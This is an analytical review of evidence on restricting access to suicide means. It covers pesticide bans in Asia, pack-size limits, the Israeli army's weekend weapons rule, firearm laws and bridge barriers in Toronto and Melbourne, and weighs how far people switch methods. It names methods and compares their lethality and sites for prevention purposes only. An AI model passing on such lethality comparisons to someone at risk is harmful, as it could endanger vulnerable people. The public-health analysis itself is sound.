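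The evidence on painkiller packs is less consistent than these figures suggest. Steeg and colleagues conclude that the limits reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. One review they included covered 12 studies, all from the United Kingdom, and only three looked at deaths. There were also few deaths to prevent, since the main painkiller accounted for 149 suicides in England and Wales in 1997, or 3% of the total. National suicide figures therefore could not show whether a small number of people switched to other methods.

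### Sri Lanka's pesticides

Pesticides account for 14% to 20% of suicides worldwide, according to Kim and colleagues, mostly in farming regions where many families keep them at home. Sri Lanka's suicide rate was below 10 per 100,000 in the 1960s. By the mid-1990s it had risen to between 47 and 57, depending on the source, and was one of the highest in the world. Pesticides caused about four in five of those deaths.

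In Undark's *A New Strategy to Reduce Suicide by Pesticide Poisoning* (2021), Michael Eddleston, who researches pesticide poisoning at the University of Edinburgh, attributes part of the rise to a "culture of self-poisoning". Young people in particular took poison to express pain or protest, sometimes after something as minor as a parent's scolding. Eddleston suggests that many did not intend to die but did because the products were so toxic. If so, the number of deaths depended heavily on which products people had at home.

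The Sri Lankan government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages from the 1980s onwards. Between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more that were causing many of the remaining deaths. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) used police records to track suicide rates in *Impact of the 2008-2011 pesticide restrictions on suicide in Sri Lanka*. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and all suicides fell from 18.3 to 14.3. Suicides by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1, so a crude estimate is that substitution offset about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides.

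Suicides by other methods had been declining before Sri Lanka's bans, and afterwards they stopped declining. Knipe, Chang and colleagues extended the trends from 2001–2010 forward to 2015 and found 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected, but 394 more suicides by other methods. On those figures, substitution offset about 42% of the fall in pesticide suicides. (Their text gives 645 additional deaths by other methods, which does not match their table and would make it 69%.) Allowing for earlier trends therefore strengthens the case that people switched methods in Sri Lanka, although it weakened that case in South Korea.

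Even so, in a separate model for all suicides, the 2015 total was 495 below the number predicted from the trend (95% confidence interval 191 to 828). When the researchers counted the effect from 2008, the first year of the phase-out, the estimated changes for 2015 were larger, with pesticide suicides 71% below the trend, other suicides 50% above it, and the total 26% below. All these estimates assume that other suicides would have kept declining at the same pace, but they may already have been levelling off. Knipe, Chang and colleagues say only that some people may have switched methods.

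Over a longer period, the bans look more successful. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that deaths by self-poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. The rate for the second most common method rose from 3 in 1975–77 to 8 in 2010–12. Even if the whole increase came from people switching methods, it would offset only about a sixth of the fall in self-poisoning.

Health Policy Watch's *WHO: One Suicide Death Every 40 Seconds* (2019) reports a World Health Organization estimate that Sri Lanka's pesticide bans led to a 70% fall in suicides and saved 93,000 lives between 1995 and 2015. The estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the entire decline to the bans. Suicide rates among people aged 17 to 25 there had begun to fall in the early 1980s, before most of the bans.

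### Fewer deaths without fewer attempts

If a ban works by making attempts less deadly, deaths should fall even when attempts don't. Sri Lankan hospital records fit this. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that between 2004 and 2010, admissions for all types of poisoning rose from 328 to 463 per 100,000 men and from 270 to 421 per 100,000 women. Over the same years, deaths per 100 pesticide admissions fell from 9.7 to 4.6 among men and from 4.1 to 2.0 among women. For both sexes, the later death rate was a little under half the earlier one (r just under 0.5), so about half of the hospital deaths would have been prevented even if everyone had still taken a pesticide.

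The records are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts because they include accidental poisonings and leave out people who died before reaching a hospital. If hospitals were also admitting more mild cases, case fatality would have fallen without any change in the pesticides. But other studies show a similar pattern. In Bangladesh, which banned a class of highly toxic pesticides in 2000, the share of pesticide patients who died in hospital fell from 15.1% to 9.5%, according to *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh*. Pesticide poisoning was still the most common form of self-harm in rural Sri Lanka when researchers planned the trial described in *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*, long after deaths had begun to fall.

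*Paraquat Prohibition and Change in the Suicide Rate and Methods* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2015) cites a Sri Lankan study that helps to explain this. About 85% of its patients had chosen their poison based on what was available. When people take whatever is within reach, a ban on one pesticide will often lead them to another, which is likely to be less toxic if the government has banned the most toxic ones first.

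Banning a milder product can make things worse if people switch to a more dangerous one. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 people admitted to hospital after deliberately poisoning themselves. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the proportion of these patients who had taken a pesticide fell by 18%, and the case fatality of pesticide poisoning fell by 67%. Bans on low-toxicity pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning, and case fatality rose after them. The most likely explanation is that people who would have taken a mild product took a more dangerous one, which would put r above 1, but a before-and-after association can't prove this.

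Undark notes that Sri Lanka had to regulate several pesticides in turn because people switched from one to another. Deaths fell despite considerable switching. A first ban may achieve little if an equally toxic product is still easy to buy, and much of its benefit may come only when a later ban removes that product too.

### South Korea and the wider evidence

South Korea banned the weedkiller paraquat and eight insecticides in 2011 and 2012. Kim and colleagues estimated that the bans prevented about 10,800 deaths over 12 years, though the interval around that estimate is very wide. *Longer term impact of pesticide bans on suicide in South Korea* (2026), which used a different method and a shorter period, estimates that the bans averted 8,353 pesticide suicides by 2019. It reports that pesticide suicide rates dropped by 15% in 2012 and a further 36% in 2013, and then declined 6% a year faster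 than before. The researchers found no shift to other kinds of poisoning and no loss of farm yields, a common worry about such bans.

Myung and colleagues had earlier reported that some people did switch to other methods. They analysed monthly suicide rates from 2005 to 2013, looking for abrupt changes in the average. Suicides by weedkillers and fungicides fell by 14.5 per 10 million people a month, while suicides by other kinds of poisoning rose by 9.0. If that whole rise came from switching, it would offset 62% of the fall. But the rise began in April 2011, seven months before the government stopped production of paraquat, so the ban can't have caused it. They also found a rise in one kind of poisoning in December 2012, just after sales became illegal. That rise is harder to dismiss, although deaths by that method had been climbing since 2008.

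Myung and colleagues also found that the total suicide rate fell by 26.2 per 10 million a month, almost twice the fall in deaths from weedkillers and fungicides. Removing a poison could not have caused a fall that large by itself. The researchers suggest that economic recovery and growing public concern about suicide may have helped.

Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, found nine studies published since 2017, all from Asia. Pesticide suicides fell in every one. Five studies also reported total suicides. Of these, three that used time-series methods recorded falls of 7% to 45%, and one found no change. Only one of the nine studies had a low risk of bias on every item the reviewers checked.

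Both ends of that range reflect more than the bans. The 45% comes from China, where pesticide suicides fell by 60.5% between 2006 and 2018. In the poorer countries that Rubbo and colleagues reviewed, pesticides accounted for at most 51% of suicides, so that fall could have reduced the total by no more than about 31%. The rest of the 45% must have come from other methods. China was also becoming more urban. In its most urban areas, pesticide suicides were already declining before the bans and declined no faster afterwards. In its least urban areas, they had been rising, and the trend reversed after two of the three rounds of restrictions, which is better evidence for the bans than the national percentage.

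The 7% comes from Taiwan, which banned paraquat in stages from 2018. Pesticides had accounted for 12.1% of suicides there, and in 2020 pesticide suicides were 44% below the expected number. Even if nobody had switched to another method, that would have reduced total suicides by only about 5%, so at least some of the 7% fall must have had another cause.

### Bans compared with licences

A government can restrict sales of a dangerous pesticide to trained or licensed people instead of banning it. Several tried this first, with mostly poor results. The United Kingdom introduced a licence for one concentrated weedkiller in 1972, and suicides with it rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland did the same in 1975, and the number rose from 7 in 1974 to 13 in 1976. These counts are small, and the products may have been growing more popular with farmers anyway. In Finland, however,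 suicides with one insecticide fell by 63% in Lim and colleagues' comparison after the country required a licence for it in 1960, and the rate for other methods stayed the same.

South Korea first restricted sales of the herbicide paraquat and later banned it. *Effect of prohibiting the use of Paraquat on pesticide-associated mortality* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2017) reports that, from 1999, only farmers who had completed safety training could get a licence to buy it. Local agricultural centres, pesticide sellers or village leaders could provide the training, and enforcement was so lenient that the licence "remained nominal". Accidental poisonings decreased, but deliberate ones increased, to more than 2,000 deaths in 2009. After the ban, pesticides' share of all deaths from injury and poisoning fell from 9.7% to 6.5%.

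The licensing years are less clear than that account suggests. Kim and colleagues' national data show pesticide suicides declining gradually from 2004, while the licences were still in force. But there was no sudden improvement after 1999 like the one after 2011.

Steeg and colleagues report the same conclusion from Lim and colleagues' review, that bans worked better than licences. One likely reason is that licences keep pesticides from people who don't farm, but most of the deaths occur in farming households, where someone has a legitimate reason to own the pesticide and everyone else in the family can reach it. Sri Lanka also requires pesticide sellers to attend a day's training and pass a written exam. The training covers storage, labels and toxicity, but not how to recognise a customer who may be suicidal.

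### Taiwan and India

Taiwan's earlier restrictions had a less encouraging outcome. The government banned 36 pesticide formulations during the 1980s and 1990s. Lin and Lu found that from 1983 to 1993, suicides by solid and liquid poisons, mainly pesticides, fell from 12.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 men and from 10.0 to 2.6 per 100,000 women. They found no general compensating rise in other methods, only a slight one among men aged 25 to 44, and the next most common method also declined.

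Extending the comparison to 2010 gives a very different answer. In Lim and colleagues' table, pesticide suicides in Taiwan fell from 7.7 per 100,000 in 1987 to 2.5 in 2010, while all suicides rose from 18.8 to 21.3. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by 7.7 per 100,000, which is 148% of the fall in pesticide suicides. Lin and Lu say they stopped at 1993 because new methods spread afterwards and they wanted a period with a simple pattern. That is a reasonable way to look for immediate switching, but it excludes delayed switching. The new methods may also have spread for reasons unrelated to pesticides, as similar ones did in places that had no bans.

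Taiwan may not be a good test either way. The farming population was shrinking as pesticide deaths fell, so it is unclear how much the bans contributed. Rubbo and colleagues also describe the early bans as poorly targeted, since they covered products that were not causing the suicides and left out paraquat, which stayed legal to sell until 2020.

*Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* (Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues, 2020) compared the pesticide regulations of the central government and all 29 states with suicide trends. Rubbo and colleagues summarise the results. After a national ban on one insecticide in 2011, pesticide suicides fell by 37% by 2015, and all suicides fell by 10% between 2011 and 2014. The southern state of Kerala had already banned that insecticide in 2005, and it banned 14 more pesticides in 2011. Pesticide suicides there fell by 48%, but by 2015 the overall suicide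 rate had risen by 3%.

In Kerala, suicides by other methods rose by more than pesticide suicides fell, which is the pattern that someone who believes in complete substitution would expect everywhere. As in the Netherlands, though, switching alone could explain the whole increase only if the alternatives were deadlier than the banned pesticides. Average income was growing by about 8% a year and unemployment was fairly stable, so neither is an obvious explanation for the rise. Without figures on attempts, or on the ages and occupations of the people who died by each method, we can't tell how many of those who died by other methods would once have used a pesticide.

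## Short crises: what happens to people who are stopped

Pesticide bans and safer household gas saved people who attempted suicide anyway. A restriction can also save people by making them wait. If the most dangerous period passes quickly, someone who can't reach one method may no longer want to die by the time they can reach another. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* calls this the fundamental assumption behind restricting access.

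Delay prevents deaths by lowering s, the share of people who switch methods. Suppose, hypothetically, that the intention to die has a half-life of one day and that people blocked from one method take three days to find another. After three days, an eighth still intend to die, so s is 0.125 and the restriction prevents about 88% of the deaths, even if the substitute is just as deadly. If the half-life is three months instead, about 98% still intend to die after three days, and the delay prevents very few deaths.

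Researchers can't observe such a half-life directly. They have followed people whom someone stopped, and they have asked survivors how quickly they acted.

### People stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom California Highway Patrol officers had stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge. The cases came from the previous 35 years, according to a 2013 Speaking of Suicide post with the same title. PsychiatryOnline reports that 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The other 6%, about 31 people, would include deaths from accidents and homicides, so at most 6% died by suicide.

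PsychiatryOnline gives the average follow-up as 26 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 35-year period. If officers had stopped people at a steady rate, the average at the end of that period would be about 17 years. It could reach 26 only if most of the stops came early, or if Seiden waited years after the last one before counting the deaths. With a shorter follow-up, the study would have missed more of the later suicides.

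Even 6% is far above normal. At roughly the American suicide rate at the time, 12 per 100,000 people a year, about 0.3% of an ordinary group would die by suicide in 26 years. The people officers stopped were still at high risk, but the great majority did not go on to kill themselves.

Officers may have stopped the less determined people, because someone who hesitates is easier to reach, so some of the 515 might never have jumped. But if only one in five, or 103 people, would have died without the officers, and all 31 later deaths were among them, the officers would still have prevented 70% of those 103 deaths. They would have prevented none only if no more than 31 of the 515 would have died without them.

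Some evidence also suggests that people who abandon a suicide attempt are nearly as determined as those who carry one out. *Aborted Suicide Attempts* reports interviews with a random sample of 135 psychiatric inpatients, more than half of whom had at some time abandoned an attempt. Intent scores for the abandoned attempts were similar to those for attempts that patients carried out. Patients who had abandoned an attempt were also nearly twice as likely as the others to have carried one out. However, these patients had stopped themselves and were all ill enough to be in hospital, so they may not resemble the people on the bridge.

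I find another difference more troubling. An officer talks to the person, and PsychiatryOnline mentions people who reached the city's hospitals for treatment after someone intervened at the bridge. A barrier only gives a person time, so Seiden's result may overstate what delay achieves without help.

### People who survived an attempt

People who survive an attempt are a second comparison group, since they certainly went beyond hesitating. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier research showing that about 2% of them die by suicide within a year, with the highest risk in the first six months. The Swedish and Finnish studies that Whitmer and Woods used for their estimate found a long-term rate of 12% to 13%, which means that roughly seven in eight survivors do not die by suicide.

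That is about twice the maximum for Seiden's group. This could be because the people on the bridge were less determined, but the countries and the length of follow-up also differ.

Many people who come through a suicidal crisis have another, so *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* goes too far when it describes these crises as short and says that people who come through one will not repeat it. Deisenhammer and colleagues note that up to two thirds of people who die by suicide have attempted it before. This is compatible with most people who survive an attempt never dying by suicide, because far more people attempt suicide than die by it.

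### How quickly people act

Simon, Swann and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had survived nearly lethal suicide attempts. An attempt counted as nearly lethal if it would probably have killed the person without emergency treatment, or if it caused an injury by a method with a high fatality rate. When asked how much time had passed between the decision and the attempt, 24% said less than five minutes, including seven people who said one second.

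Another result from the same study is more directly relevant to substitution. Of the 149 people who answered a question about other methods, 109 (73%) said they had not considered any. Someone with no second method in mind will need time to think of one and reach it, and a short crisis may be over by then.

Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (48%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt, and 74% said that ten minutes or less had passed between the decision and the attempt.

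These figures measure the time from deciding on suicide to attempting it, though people often cite them as the length of a suicidal crisis. Someone who attempted suicide five minutes after deciding to might have stayed just as determined for a week if a locked door had stopped them. The interviews show how little time there is to step in and how much depends on what is within reach at that moment. Only follow-up studies like Seiden's can show what happens to people who are stopped.

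The answers also depend on memory and on how people want to present what they did. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate an attempt, perhaps unintentionally. A "decision" may also be hard to date, because an attempt can be sudden even when the person has had suicidal thoughts for years. In *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, 44% of people who had attempted suicide on a road described the attempt as impulsive or unplanned. Of seven people the researchers interviewed at length, five used words like "impulse" or "urge", but three had lived with suicidal thoughts for many years.

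Interviewing only survivors may be the most serious weakness. Imagine 100 people who attempt suicide, half within minutes of deciding and half after long planning. If 10% of those who acted quickly die and 30% of those who planned die, then 56% of the survivors acted quickly, but only 25% of those who died did. Using interviews with survivors to draw conclusions about those who died would therefore overstate how many of them acted quickly.

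*Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that this has happened. It says that people who die by suicide have thought about it for weeks, months or even years beforehand, and that impulsive attempts are less lethal. Part of the Houston data fits this account. Among people who had expected to die, 17% had acted within five minutes, compared with 38% of those who had not expected to die.

But Simon and colleagues chose people who nearly died, which reduces the problem. In that group, quick attempts did about as much physical damage as slow ones. Of the people with severe injuries or poisoning, 28% had acted within five minutes, against 23% of the rest. *Studying Survivors of Nearly Lethal Suicide Attempts*, a commentary published alongside the Houston study, suggests this is because the danger of an attempt depends heavily on what is available and may have little to do with how much the person wanted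 to die. If that is right, some people who act on impulse do die, because something deadly was close by.

### The Israeli army's weekend rule

Young Israelis serve in the army from the age of 18, and many go home at weekends. They used to take their weapons with them, but in 2006 the army ordered soldiers to leave them on base. In *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy*, Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues (2010) found that the suicide rate then fell by 40%. Most of the fall came from fewer firearm suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. Means Matter's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography* adds that firearms had accounted for about 90% of the army's suicides in 2003–2005, and that the lower rate was measured in 2007–2008.

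This is unusually close to a direct test of the effect of delay. A soldier without a weapon on Saturday would have it back within a day or two, so if the intention to die had lasted, the deaths should have moved to weekdays.

The numbers are small, though. The army had 28 suicides in 2004 and 33 in 2005, according to *Suicide accounts for 1/2 of IDF fatalities in 2005* (Frenkel, 2005). A 40% fall from about 30 a year is 12 fewer deaths a year, or 24 over the two years in Lubin and colleagues' study. If about half of the suicides had happened on weekdays, we would expect 30 weekday deaths in two years, and chance would often move that count by five or six. So the study could easily have missed five or six deaths that were postponed to weekdays, but it could hardly have missed 24.

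Soldiers also don't seem to have switched methods in large numbers. If 90 of every 100 suicides had involved a firearm and the rule had prevented 40 of those, with nobody switching methods, firearms would account for 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%. *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces* (Shelef, Tatsa-Laur and colleagues, 2016) gives the actual share for 2007–2012 as 84%. *The Airman's Edge Project*, which describes a programme for the US Air Force, says that the Israeli rule reduced firearm suicides by 70%. That figure probably refers to weekends. It can't be true of all firearm suicides, because total suicides fell by only 40%, so suicides by other methods would have had to more than triple, and firearms would account for less than half of the deaths.

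Several things other than the rule could have lowered the rate. The army acted after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one even if nothing is done. The army also made many other changes at the same time. *A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* (Shelef, Laur and colleagues, 2015) describes a programme that placed mental health officers in units, trained commanders to ask soldiers directly about suicidal thoughts, and tried to reduce the shame of seeking help. The 2016 study, which covered 1.17 million conscripts, attributes a 57% reduction to the whole programme. Suicides among conscripts fell from an average of 24.6 a year in 1992–2005 to 12.7 in 2006–2012.

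Adjusted for changes in who was serving, the suicide rate among male recruits was already falling by about 3.5% a year before the programme. The midpoints of the two periods are ten and a half years apart, so that trend would have lowered the rate by about 31% by itself. However, the unadjusted rates hardly moved before 2006. They were 39 per 100,000 for men who joined in 1992–1996 and 38 for those who joined in 2003–2005, then 20 and 13 for the next two groups.

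Suicide was probably also becoming less common among young men outside the army. The Jerusalem Post's *Sixteen Israeli soldiers committed suicide in 2017* gives the national rate for men aged 15 to 24 as 11.7 per 100,000 in 2001–2003 and 5.5 in 2011–2013, a fall of 53%. That age group includes soldiers, so the decline in the army accounts for some of the national fall, but probably not all of it.

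The weekend pattern is the best answer to these doubts, because better commanders, more mental health officers and a healthier generation should have reduced weekday suicides too. I think the rule probably prevented many suicides, though it may have reduced them by less than 40%.

The figures from after the army relaxed the rule are harder to interpret. Ynetnews' *Suicide in Israel on decline* reports that the chief of staff decided to let combat soldiers take their weapons home again. The army had 16 suicides in 2017 and nine in 2018, the lowest number in five years, according to Shoval (2019), in *Number of suicides by IDF soldiers plummets in 2018*. If the rule had been preventing suicides, we might have expected an increase. But the change applied only to combat soldiers, and Frenkel's report of the original announcement says the rule covered noncombat units, so the army may have kept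 it for most of the people it was meant to protect. The rest of the prevention programme may also have offset the change.

### Firearms elsewhere

A Swiss army reform allows a cleaner comparison. Soldiers there keep their army weapons at home, and the reform halved the number of soldiers between March 2003 and February 2004. *Change in suicide rates in Switzerland before and after firearm restriction* (2013), led by the psychiatrist Thomas Reisch, compared suicide rates before and after the reform in men aged 18 to 43, who were affected by it, and in two groups that were not.

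Suicide fell among the younger men but did not change significantly in the comparison groups. Psychiatric News (2013) reports a small rise in railway suicides and no significant sign that people were turning to other methods. It quotes Reisch saying that the reform "wasn't intended to be a suicide prevention measure". The result is more convincing than the Israeli one in one respect, because no prevention campaign began alongside the reform.

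Evidence about civilian gun laws is weaker. In their umbrella review, Steeg and colleagues included six reviews of firearm restrictions, covering 38 studies, and gave five of the six their lowest quality grade. One of them, now more than 20 years old, found its 15 studies too limited to show whether the laws affected suicide. A newer review of 27 studies, 25 of them American, found fewer suicides after restrictions, but the effects were small and the methods had serious limitations.

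A review of suicide among young people found that firearm suicides fell in five of six studies, while total suicides did not. Some young people may have switched to other methods. But according to the review, few young people in those countries used firearms, so the total might barely have changed even if nobody switched.

We should also expect small effects from laws that cover few guns. Many American laws apply to new purchases and don't remove guns that people already own. Steeg and colleagues suggest that restrictions may be weaker where households have several guns, and that poor data on gun ownership makes any effect harder to detect. The Israeli rule, by contrast, removed a specific weapon from a soldier's home on the days the soldier was there.

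Broader bans can have clearer results. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* reports that firearm suicides in Washington, D.C. fell by 23% after the city banned the purchase and possession of handguns in 1976, with no increase in suicides by other methods. After Canada tightened its gun laws a year later, there were slight signs that people switched to other methods.

Waiting periods between buying a gun and collecting it depend on delay more directly than any other civilian policy. According to the same review, the risk of firearm suicide is highest just after a purchase and drops steeply after the first week, which suggests that some people buy a gun during a crisis that a week's wait might outlast. Steeg and colleagues found one relevant study in the reviews they covered. American states that required background checks or waiting periods for handguns had lower rates of firearm suicide,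 but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low because such states may differ in many other ways.

Locking guns away at home is another way to create a delay. U.S. Medicine's *Unsecured Firearms in Storage Also an Issue* describes a study in which American soldiers who stored their own firearms unsecured were at greater risk of suicide. The study recorded storage and risk at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Soldiers may leave a gun unlocked because they are already thinking about suicide. *Suicide attempt trends leading up to and following gun lock changes* examined suicide attempts after a 2013 change in US military law. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, firearms did not become a smaller share of attempts, although the ratio of survivors to deaths rose.

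### Whom delay does not protect

A delay of a few days does little for someone who has planned for months. In Innsbruck, a large group of patients had acted within minutes, while a smaller group had had suicidal thoughts for at least a day. Patients who had taken more than ten minutes scored higher on a standard scale of suicidal intent, averaging 17.2 against 13.1 for those who had acted faster. Delays may therefore be least likely to stop the people who are most likely to die when they act.

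Depression had a similar effect in Houston. Half of the people who were not depressed had acted within five minutes, compared with a fifth of those who were. Only 20 people were not depressed, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference remained after Simon and colleagues adjusted for other factors. *The Airman's Edge Project* mentions data suggesting that safe storage of firearms protects people without mental illness more than those with it.

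This limits how far the Israeli result applies to other people. The army screens recruits, and 97% of the conscripts in the 2016 study had no psychiatric diagnosis when they joined. They were young, mostly healthy people under sudden strain, so waiting out a weekend was more likely to be enough for them.

People with a lasting illness can still have short crises, but they have more of them. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, and the average was 3.4 attempts. A police officer who stops such a person once helps with one crisis, whereas a permanent restriction is still there for the next. But the person also has more time to learn about other methods, so s may rise with each crisis. Making a method less deadly could still help people whom delay does not, because it doesn't depend on the crisis passing.

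The evidence that crises pass within minutes or days comes overwhelmingly from people without psychosis. Eight of the 82 patients in Innsbruck had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the researchers did not report those patients' answers separately. The findings can't be applied to delusions, which often last much longer.

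## Bridge barriers: other sites, effort and incomplete coverage

A barrier restricts access at one bridge but leaves other bridges, cliffs and tall buildings open, so someone who turns away from it can use the same method elsewhere, perhaps in the same city on the same day. The second site is often about as dangerous, so r is close to 1 and the share of deaths prevented is roughly 1 − s. Bridges are therefore a harder test of the claim that restriction is pointless than pesticides are.

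### Deaths at other sites

In 2013, Jane Pirkis and colleagues pooled nine studies of barriers. They found 86% fewer deaths a year at the protected sites, 44% more at nearby sites and 28% fewer jumping deaths overall, according to Merli and Costanza (2024) in *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*. If all three figures described the same group of deaths, the rise at nearby sites would have offset about 41% of the fall at the protected ones, which is substantial but well short of complete displacement.

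The 44% figure was always uncertain. Merli and Costanza point out that most of the studies behind it recorded few deaths, and that its confidence interval made a fall at nearby sites almost as likely as a rise. Too and colleagues, who include Pirkis, say that one Toronto study was largely responsible for the figure, and that later data from the city no longer showed the rise.

Their own analysis, which included more studies, found no change at nearby sites of the same type (a rate ratio of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.38) or at more distant ones (0.99, from 0.76 to 1.29). At sites of a different or unspecified type, such as buildings when the barrier was on a bridge, the ratio was 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58). This last ratio is the worrying one, but it depends on how the studies are weighted. The raw total of deaths at those sites fell from 12.2 to 10.6 per year of study.

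A better test is whether all deaths by the same method fell, because that total includes anyone who moved to another site. It fell by 23% (8% to 35%). From the raw counts, the protected sites had accounted for about 23% of these deaths, so a 91% fall there should have reduced the total by about 21% if nobody had gone elsewhere. The best estimate is therefore no displacement at all. At the weak end of the interval, with a fall of only 8%, about three fifths of the prevented deaths would have happened at other sites. (This is rough, because the studies that reported each figure were not exactly the same ones.)

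Most of these studies did not adjust for population growth, which would make displacement look larger than it was. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* gives a separate pooled ratio of 1.01 for nearby sites, with a narrower interval of 0.85 to 1.20.

### Toronto's two answers

Before the city finished a barrier at Toronto's Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003, about nine people a year died there, more than at any other North American bridge except the Golden Gate. Mark Sinyor and Anthony Levitt published the first evaluation in 2010, using four years of data from after the barrier was built, and for a while it was the best evidence that barriers only shift deaths to other sites. According to a University of Bristol summary, deaths at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to zero, but deaths at other bridges rose from 8.7 to 14.2, and jumping deaths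 across the city went from 56.4 to 56.6. The yearly increase was 5.5 deaths at other bridges and about 4 at buildings and other structures.

Seven years later, with 11 years of data from before the barrier and 11 from after, the same group found that the rise at other bridges had gone (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017, *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*). Adjusted for population, deaths from all bridges in Toronto fell from 18.8 a year to 10.0, a drop almost exactly equal to the yearly deaths at the viaduct before the barrier. Merli and Costanza describe this as a change from a 63% rise at nearby bridges to a 20% fall, but the 63% covers every other bridge in the city and the 20% only those within walking distance. For every other bridge, the later figure was a 3% rise.

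Jumping deaths across the whole city fell from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Excluding the viaduct, they rose from about 48 to 51, mostly because of deaths at buildings, while suicides by other methods fell by 16%. If jumping deaths away from the viaduct would otherwise also have fallen by 16%, the additional deaths outnumber those the barrier prevented. But they might not have fallen that much. More people may have been living in high-rise buildings, for example, and the rise at buildings could itself have been due to chance. The 2017 results are much clearer evidence that people did not switch to other bridges than that they did not go elsewhere at all.

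Sinyor and colleagues think newspaper coverage explains the difference between the two studies. Eleven large news outlets published 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct between 1998 and 2003, of which 96 mentioned the cost of the barrier and 49 were negative about it. Some of these said that people would find another way to die. Each additional article about the viaduct was associated with a 1.1% rise in bridge deaths across the city in the following year, so 20 more articles would correspond to a rise of about a quarter.

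This could explain the temporary rise in deaths at other bridges. It doesn't explain why the city's total didn't fall, because the same articles were associated with fewer deaths at buildings, and the researchers found no significant link between the articles and total jumping deaths. The coverage may have affected where people jumped more than whether they jumped.

A third study extended the data to 2020. The psychiatrist David Gratzer summarises it as showing that the barrier "worked and continues to work". Bridge deaths dropped by 49% after the barrier went up and did not rebound. The ratio for suicides by other methods was 1.04, which the researchers treated as no change. But Toronto had more than 200 of those deaths a year, so a 4% increase would be eight or nine more, about as many as used to die at the viaduct each year. The ratio could therefore reflect either complete substitution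 or chance. The researchers' estimate of 150 lives saved is close to nine a year for 17 years, which is correct only if almost none of the people the barrier stopped died some other way.

### Melbourne's larger fall

Jumping suicides were more concentrated at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne than at the viaduct. The bridge accounted for nearly 40% of jumping suicides in the state of Victoria between 1990 and 2008, and the next most common site accounted for 1.6%. Work on a barrier began in March 2009 and ended in April 2011. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* reports 95 deaths at the bridge in the 110 months before the work and none in the 105 months after it.

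Jumping suicides across the state were 65% below the expected number after the barrier was installed (95% credible interval 46% to 78%). Preventing every death at the West Gate Bridge could have reduced them by only about 41%. The rest of the decrease came from an estimated 69% decrease at other bridges, most of which had no new barrier, and a smaller decrease at buildings and cliffs that could easily be due to chance.

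The researchers had not expected suicides to fall at other bridges. They tentatively attribute the fall to "cognitive availability", meaning that people are more likely to choose a method that comes readily to mind. People in Victoria had associated the West Gate Bridge with suicide for decades. Once deaths there stopped, people may have talked and read less about it, and fewer people in a crisis may have thought of any bridge. On this account, a barrier also protects people at other sites instead of displacing them there. The reverse may have happened in Toronto, where newspaper coverage of the public argument over a barrier could have kept bridges in people's minds.

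The raw counts don't show the fall that this idea is meant to explain. Deaths at other bridges went from 43 in the 110 months before the work to 75 in the 130 months after it began. Deaths at buildings, cliffs and similar places rose from 93 before the work to 143 after it ended. Victoria's growing population accounts for some of the rise. Most of the improvement, however, is relative to a rising trend that the model projects forward. The 65% is right only if the state would have had more than 400 jumping deaths without the barrier in the 105 months after the work ended, compared with 231 in the 110 months before it began. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume a constant trend, because there were too few deaths each month to test it.

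Jumping's share of all suicides, a cruder measure that needs no projection, fell from 4.6% to 3.6%. If the deaths at the West Gate Bridge had simply disappeared, it would have fallen to about 2.7%, so on this measure other sites offset nearly half of the benefit. The true offset is probably smaller if jumping was already becoming more common, as the model suggests. A substantial net benefit seems likely either way, but the 65% figure is much less certain than the zero at the bridge.

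The rate ratio for all suicides in Victoria was 1.01 (0.93 to 1.11). The bridge had accounted for about 2% of them, far too few for a change there to be detectable in the total. The researchers did not examine whether people had switched methods.

### Attachment to one place

People who can't use one bridge may not go to the next because many have a particular place in mind. Merli and Costanza cite interviews with people who survived attempts at the Golden Gate Bridge, who described it as iconic or as having a special meaning for them. Some said they would not have considered any other place or method. Few people have survived to give such interviews, and nobody can be sure what they would have done. But their accounts are consistent with an Australian study, cited by Too and colleagues, in which more than 70% of those who died at well-known sites lived over five kilometres away.

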